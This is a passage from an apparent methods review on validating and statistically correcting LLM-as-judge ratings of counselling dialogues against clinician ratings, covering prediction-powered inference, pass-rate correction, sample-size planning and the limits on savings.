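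The test can also penalise a model for agreeing with a perceptive minority. If three clinicians give a session 4, 4 and 1, a model that gives a 4 beats the dissenting clinician and ties with the other two, while a model that gives a 1 ties with all three. The paper's suggested remedies are to give more weight to sessions that even one rater flags, or to raters with more expertise.

Omar and colleagues simulated raters who tended to give the same wrong answers. When the models didn't share this tendency, the original test passed 18% of those that were less accurate than the raters, above the 5% that Omar and colleagues allowed. Their new version passed 2%. Neither version can detect an error that the raters and the model share, which is another reason for clinicians to check facts item by item against the transcript.

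### Trying many judges

The more judges a researcher tries, the more likely one is to pass by luck. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the alt-test to the grading of students' answers in economics and medicine. Of the 5,787 combinations evaluated, 41.87% passed, but at least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of the 103 grading criteria (87.4%).

As the paper acknowledges, the second figure shows the best these models could do, not what to expect from a judge chosen in advance. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction accounts for the number of clinicians in one test but not for the number of judges tried. A researcher who wants to try several judges should choose the best on one set of dialogues and test it on another.

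### When a pass no longer holds

A pass applies only to the model version, prompt, rubric and kind of dialogue tested. Changing the prompt alone can reverse the result. When Calderon and colleagues added four rated examples to the prompt for LGBTeen, Gemini 1.5 Flash's average winning rate on samples of 100 items rose from 0.02 to 0.61. The same change lowered GPT-4o's from 0.55 to 0.03.

Changing the source of the dialogues can matter as much. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o agreed with clinicians much more closely on one chatbot's conversations than on another's. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results can be biased when a judge is more accurate on some parts of an evaluation set than on others.

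Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend testing each domain separately and applying the correction to all the p-values together. With five sources of dialogue and three clinicians for each, there are 15 p-values, and the cut-offs run from 0.001 to 0.015. The p-value of 0.017 in the worked example is above all of these cut-offs, so it would no longer count as a win.

Some changes require a new test but no new work from clinicians:

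| What has changed | How to retest | New clinician ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or settings | Run the new judge on dialogues clinicians have already rated | No |
| Wording or examples in the prompt | The same, leaving out dialogues used to develop the prompt | Only if too few dialogues remain |
| Rubric or rating scale | Have clinicians and model rate a sample with the new rubric | Yes |
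| Generator, client group, language or clinical problem | Have clinicians and model rate a sample from the new source | Yes |

A provider can also change a model without changing its name, so it helps to keep a fixed set of rated dialogues and run the judge on it regularly. Suppose the judge suddenly flags twice as many new sessions as before. If its ratings of the fixed set have also changed, the judge has changed. If those ratings are the same, the new sessions are probably different, and clinicians need to rate some of them.

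## Using a small set of clinician ratings to correct the model's

Supplementing uses both clinician and model ratings. The model rates every dialogue, clinicians rate a random subset, and the researcher uses the differences between the two sets of ratings on that subset to correct the model's results for all the dialogues. Kim calls this two-stage sampling. She criticises the usual practice of collecting expert ratings only to justify using the model and then leaving them out of the main analysis.

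Suppose a model judge gives 1,000 generated counselling sessions an average of 4.60 out of 5. Clinicians rate 100 of them, drawn at random, and give them an average of 3.90. The model's average on the same 100 sessions is 4.55, which is 0.65 points above the clinicians' average. Subtracting 0.65 from 4.60 gives a corrected average of 3.95 for all 1,000 sessions.

The result differs slightly from the clinicians' own 3.90 because the model scored the 100 sessions 0.05 points lower than the full thousand. The clinicians probably drew a slightly weaker batch, and the correction allows for that. In symbols, with $M_i$ the model's score for dialogue $i$, $C_i$ the clinicians' score, $N$ dialogues in all and $n$ in the random subset $S$, the corrected average is

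$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(C_i - M_i)$$

Its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_C^2}{N} + \left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)\sigma_D^2$$

where $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' scores and $\sigma_D$ that of the differences between clinicians and model. If the clinicians' scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the model's scores and the differences each have one of 0.6, the three possible estimates compare like this:

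| Estimate | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 1,000 sessions | 4.60 | 4.56 to 4.64 |
| Clinicians alone, 100 sessions | 3.90 | 3.74 to 4.06 |
| Corrected | 3.95 | 3.83 to 4.07 |

The interval from the model's ratings alone is the narrowest, but it is far from the clinicians' average. The corrected interval is about as narrow as one from 165 clinician ratings alone.

### Why the estimate survives a poor judge

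Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) gave this approach its current name in *Prediction-Powered Inference* and showed that its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions. The idea is older, and Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that survey statisticians know its formula for estimating an average as the difference estimator.

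If every session is equally likely to be chosen at random for clinician rating, the average difference between the model's and clinicians' ratings in that subset is an unbiased estimate of the average difference across the whole set, whatever errors the model makes. Even a judge that gave every session a 5 would be 1.10 points too high on the subset, so the corrected average would be 5 − 1.10 = 3.90, which matches the clinicians' average for the subset.

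The draw can also favour some dialogues over others, as long as the researcher knows by how much. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that clinicians rate dialogue $i$, and let $\delta_i$ be 1 if they rated it and 0 if they didn't. The estimate becomes

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[M_i + \frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}(C_i - M_i)\right]$$

This is a doubly robust estimator, a type that statisticians developed for missing data. It is valid if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. In most missing-data problems researchers have to estimate both, but here, as Kim stresses, they set the probabilities themselves, so those are always right.

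Ignoring the sampling probabilities can substantially bias the corrected average. Suppose the model scored 100 of the 1,000 sessions at 3 or below, and clinicians rated 50 of those and 50 of the other 900. Their scores are on average 0.10 points below the model's in the first group and 0.70 below in the second. A plain average of the 100 differences gives a correction of 0.40, which lowers the model's average from 4.60 to 4.20. Weighting each rated session by the number of sessions it represents, 2 in the first group and 18 in the second, gives a correction of 0.64 and an average of 3.96.

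Song and colleagues show that every method they tested, including an average of the human ratings alone, is biased when the choice of which items clinicians rate depends on the quality they are rating.

### When the model's scores make the estimate less precise

A poor judge can widen the interval, though it doesn't bias the estimate. Suppose another judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 and a correlation of only 0.3 with the clinicians' scores. The corrected average would have a margin of ±0.21 points, compared with ±0.16 using the clinicians' ratings alone.

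A later version of the method, which Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, describes, prevents most of this loss by giving the model's scores a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \bar{C}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{M}_N - \bar{M}_n)$$

Here $\bar{C}_n$ and $\bar{M}_n$ are the clinicians' and the model's averages on the subset, and $\bar{M}_N$ is the model's average on the full set. A $\lambda$ of 1 gives the simple correction (3.90 + 0.05 = 3.95), and a $\lambda$ of 0 uses only the clinicians' ratings. The best $\lambda$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, multiplied by the clinicians' standard deviation and divided by the model's. For the weak judge it is 0.24, which reduces the margin to 0.15.

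The weighted version is never worse than using clinician ratings alone in large samples, but it can be in small ones, because the researcher has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same few ratings. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the weighted version helps only if the correlation between model and human ratings exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of human ratings. For normally distributed data, Song and colleagues give that threshold as $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of dialogues with human ratings. This is 0.25 for 18 dialogues, 0.19 for 30 and 0.10 for 100.

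### Correcting a pass rate

Researchers who use pass/fail labels have a second option, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend. It comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Sensitivity here means the share of acceptable dialogues that the judge passes, and specificity the share of unacceptable ones that it fails. The true pass rate is

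$$\frac{\text{judge's pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This simply reverses the equation that turns a true rate into the rate a judge reports. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.40, and passes 85% of 1,000 dialogues. The true rate is then 0.25 / 0.38, or about 66%:

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
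| Judge passes | 645 | 205 | 850 |
| Judge fails | 13 | 137 | 150 |
| Total | 658 | 342 | 1,000 |

The judge hardly ever fails a good dialogue, but it passes 60% of the bad ones, which adds 205 dialogues to its pass count.

The denominator is Youden's J, here 0.38. Dividing by it multiplies any error in the judge's pass rate by 2.6. The two error rates are themselves uncertain, since the researcher has to estimate them from the clinicians' subset. If the true specificity were 0.30 and not 0.40, the same 85% would imply a true rate of 54%. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one variance:

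$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

In this formula $p$ is the judge's pass rate on $n$ dialogues and $\theta$ the true rate. The judge's specificity $q_0$ comes from $m_0$ unacceptable dialogues and its sensitivity $q_1$ from $m_1$ acceptable ones. With 100 clinician labels, 66 acceptable and 34 unacceptable, the margins are roughly as follows:

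| Estimate | Pass rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 dialogues | 85% | ±2 |
| Clinicians alone, 100 dialogues | 66% | ±9 |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction | 66% | ±17 |
| Correction by average difference | 66% | ±8 |

A researcher who used the sensitivity–specificity correction here would have done better using the clinician ratings alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, whenever the labelled dialogues are a random sample, the average-difference method has a strictly smaller variance in large samples than this correction.

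Lee and colleagues calculate that, with unlimited model ratings, their correction can beat human labels alone only if the model's sensitivity and specificity, assumed equal, are at least about 85%. Even at 90%, it helps only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

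### When the clinicians' dialogues differ from the rest

Unlike the average-difference method, the sensitivity–specificity correction still works when the share of acceptable dialogues differs between the labelled set and the new one, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the researcher has an older labelled set in which clinicians pass 50% of the dialogues and the judge, with the same error rates as before, passes 79%. The average-difference method subtracts 29 points from 85% and gets 56%. The sensitivity–specificity correction still gives 66%, because it uses only the two error rates. Lee and colleagues prefer it mainly for this reason.

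It fails if the judge's error rates change. Suppose a researcher calibrates a judge on dialogues from generator A and applies the same correction to generator B, whose faults are harder to spot:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 60% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Judge's pass rate | 78.5% | 85% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 70% | 82% |
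| Corrected with each generator's own error rates | 70% | 60% |

B leads A by 6.5 points in the judge's raw pass rates, but its true pass rate is 10 points lower than A's. Correcting both generators' pass rates with the judge's error rates on A increases B's false lead to 12 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with real data. Two small models answered biology exam questions, and two larger models judged the answers. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's. When both small models shared one calibration, an estimate for the biology answers pointed in the wrong direction with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference and its interval. The interval must include zero for the systems to share a calibration, but this doesn't prove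 that sharing is safe, especially with few labels.

The VERA-MH and CoRPS-Dial results suggest that researchers should expect error rates to change in clinical studies. In the earlier example, the judge gives real dialogues an average of 7 and generated ones 7.5, while clinicians give them 8 and 6. Pooling equal numbers of both kinds yields a correction of −0.25, which lowers both averages equally, so the generated dialogues still score higher. Separate corrections of +1 for real dialogues and −1.5 for generated ones recover the clinicians' averages. Each source of dialogue therefore needs its own random subset rated by clinicians.

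### How many clinician ratings a study needs

Kim turns the design into a sample-size calculation. The researcher first decides how many clinician ratings, $n^*$, the study would need without a model. The other ingredient is $R^2$, the squared correlation between the clinicians' ratings and the ones predicted from the model's. A design with $n$ clinician ratings and $N$ model ratings is equally precise if

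$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{R^2}{N} + \frac{1-R^2}{n} \qquad\text{or}\qquad n = \frac{1-R^2}{1/n^* - R^2/N}$$

For a target of 200 ratings, an $R^2$ of 0.70 and 2,000 model ratings, the formula gives 0.30 / (0.005 − 0.00035) = 64.5, so 65 clinician ratings are enough. As $N$ grows, $R^2/N$ approaches zero and $n$ approaches $n^*(1-R^2)$, so adding model ratings cannot reduce $n$ below 60. Kim also offers a design with 100 clinician ratings and 400 model ratings, which leaves a small margin over the 350 model ratings the formula requires.

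An $R^2$ of 0.70 means a correlation of 0.84, higher than most judges in studies of counselling reach on single dialogues. The saving shrinks quickly with weaker judges:

| $R^2$ | Clinician ratings needed with 2,000 model ratings | Minimum with unlimited model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.50 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.40 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.20 | 164 | 160 |
| 0 | 200 | 200 |

The calculation requires a value of $R^2$ before the study begins, usually from a pilot. If the pilot suggests 0.70 and the true value is 0.40, the 65 clinician ratings will be equivalent to 106 rather than 200. Kim advises planning with a cautiously low value or trying several.

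Turned around, the same equation shows how many clinician ratings a finished study is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - R^2(1 - n/N)}$$

In the study by Meng and colleagues, combining the experts' ratings of 120 sessions with GLM-5's ratings of all 6,000 would be about as precise as having experts rate 168 sessions for progress (where expert and model ratings have a correlation of 0.54), 124 for adherence (0.17) and 120 for empathy (0.03). The correlation for empathy is too low for the weighted correction to help, so it would be better to report the experts' average alone.

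Clinicians can also concentrate on the dialogues where the model predicts them badly. In Kim's example there are two groups of 500 items, with an $R^2$ of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and the target is again 200 ratings. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares that clinicians rate in each group, the design has to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{200} = \frac{1}{1000}\left[1 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p_1}{p_1}\cdot 0.2 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p_2}{p_2}\cdot 0.7\right]$$

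The design that needs the fewest ratings makes each group's share proportional to the square root of $1-R^2$, which gives 6.5% and 12.1%. Clinicians then rate 33 items in the first group and 61 in the second, for a total of 94. Kim compares this with a design that needs 195 ratings, but that design deliberately assigns most of them to the group the model predicts well. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take 102 ratings, only eight more than the best design. Across the designs Kim tried, the saving over equal rates was at most 12.9%.

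Kim suggests using criteria as groups, which makes sense for a study that reports one overall average, but a study that reports each criterion separately needs enough ratings for each. Kim's formulas assume that each item is a single reply with one human rating, and Kim leaves extending them to whole conversations to future work. Treating each dialogue as one item with one combined clinician score is a reasonable way to apply the formulas.

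### A limit on the saving

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. A study that needs 200 clinician labels without a model judge would still need at least 100 with one.

The proof assumes that clinicians and the judge both give pass/fail labels, that clinicians label a uniformly random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels, not the content of the dialogues. Under these conditions, the judge's labels can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of labels. The proof also assumes that the judge's raw agreement with clinicians is at least 50% but no higher than the share of dialogues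 that clinicians pass. Then $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5, so the factor can't exceed 2.

If clinicians fail 10% of dialogues and the judge disagrees with them on at least 10% of all dialogues, the judge makes at least as many errors as there are failing dialogues. It must then raise at least as many false alarms as the number of failing dialogues it catches, so at most half of its flags are right. For a judge that does better than chance, $\rho^2$ is at most the share of failing dialogues it catches multiplied by the share of its flags that are right. $\rho^2$ therefore can't exceed 0.5, even if the judge catches every failing dialogue.

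High agreement therefore doesn't show how much a judge's ratings can reduce the number of clinician labels needed. Two judges in the earlier safety example had the same 94% raw agreement, but one found two of five unsafe sessions and the other found 47 of 50. Combining 100 clinician labels with the first judge's ratings would give an estimate at most as precise as one from 116 clinician labels alone. With the second judge's ratings, the estimate could be as precise as one from 443.

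The limit doesn't apply to the second judge because its 94% agreement is well above the 50% of sessions that are safe. Dorner and colleagues allow for such cases, where judging is much easier than doing the task. Checking whether a counsellor asked about suicide is easier than counselling, so a good judge of a mediocre generator may save more than half of the clinician ratings. For pass/fail labels, Kim's threefold saving needs a judge of this kind. Splitting the dialogues into groups can also avoid the limit, but in tests by Dorner and colleagues it rarely saved more than a factor of two when the strongest models were being judged.

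The experiments used general-purpose benchmarks and models from 2024. The factor stayed below 2 in nearly every case, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Newer judges are more accurate, but so are the generators they rate, and the limit depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the generator's.

### Running the correction in practice

The September 2026 guidance for evalstats, Arawjo's free statistics software, covers the steps where researchers are most likely to go wrong, starting with tuning. If researchers adjust the prompt until the judge matches the clinicians on the 100 rated sessions, the judge will look better on those sessions than on the other 900, and the correction will be too small. Even changing a few words after looking through the disagreements counts as tuning. The judge needs a development set separate from the dialogues used for the correction. When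 Song and colleagues broke this rule with data on house prices, the intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

Researchers should then randomly select dialogues from each condition for the clinicians to rate, aiming for at least 30 per condition and never using fewer than 15. If two generators write sessions for the same client profiles, clinicians should rate both sessions for each selected profile.

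Arawjo's most emphatic advice is to apply the correction however good the agreement looks. His example uses 860 essays by learners of English on four topics. Six inexpensive models scored the essays, and their average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with two human raters on a random subset. A test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and slightly underrated another. The corrected test used 30 human-rated essays per topic and found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Over 300 repetitions with different random subsets, it gave a false positive 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

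In his simulations with scores from 1 to 5, false positives were most frequent at a weighted kappa of 0.80 to 0.90. A judge with little random error scores very consistently, so even a small bias towards one group becomes statistically significant.

Correction can also reveal a difference that is missing from the judge's scores. In a simulated example, Arawjo gave a judge a bias toward long feedback that almost exactly cancelled the benefit of a plainer writing style. The judge's scores put the plain version 0.08 points behind on a 25-point scale. With 15 human ratings per version, the corrected estimate put it 1.43 points ahead, close to the true difference of 1.5.

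Arawjo recommends using a judge when its squared correlation ($R^2$) with human ratings is at least 0.4 (a kappa of about 0.6), which makes each human rating worth about one and a half. Below 0.2 (a kappa of about 0.43), he would either drop the judge and analyse the human ratings alone, or improve it and check it again on separate data. Kim is more permissive, arguing that even a modest $R^2$ reduces the number of reviews needed. Both can be right, depending on the size of the study. At an $R^2$ of 0.2, a study that needs 200 clinician ratings could save up to 40 of them, or nearly seven hours at ten minutes each, while a study with 30 ratings might gain nothing.

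If the judge matches the clinicians on all 30 items in the subset, the formula calculates the interval as if the judge never made errors. This can easily happen with safety labels, because a small random sample may contain no harmful dialogue that the judge missed. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per condition, one that the judge rates slightly too high and one slightly too low, and disclosing them.

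### What the correction leaves unrepaired

Correction fixes averages and rates but not the scores of individual dialogues. Subtracting 0.65 turns every model score of 5 into 4.35, regardless of what happened in the session. If the differences between clinician and model scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the clinicians' score for such a session could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 5. Subtracting the same amount from every score also leaves their order unchanged, so a filter that keeps the model's top half would still keep the same sessions.

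Correction also can't remove errors in the clinician ratings themselves. If the clinicians score 0.3 points too generously, the corrected average will be 0.3 points too high, and its interval won't account for that error. Random errors cancel out in an average score but not in a rate. When 5% of sessions are unsafe, the clinician in the earlier example, who labels 90% of sessions correctly, flags 14%. The corrected rate will also centre on 14% unless other clinicians check the flags first.

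Errors that clinicians share are harder to remove. In the study by Shah and colleagues, a correction based on the therapists' general scores for faithfulness would favour the models' fluent but less faithful notes. Having the therapists score more notes in the same way would narrow the interval but leave it centred on the wrong answer.
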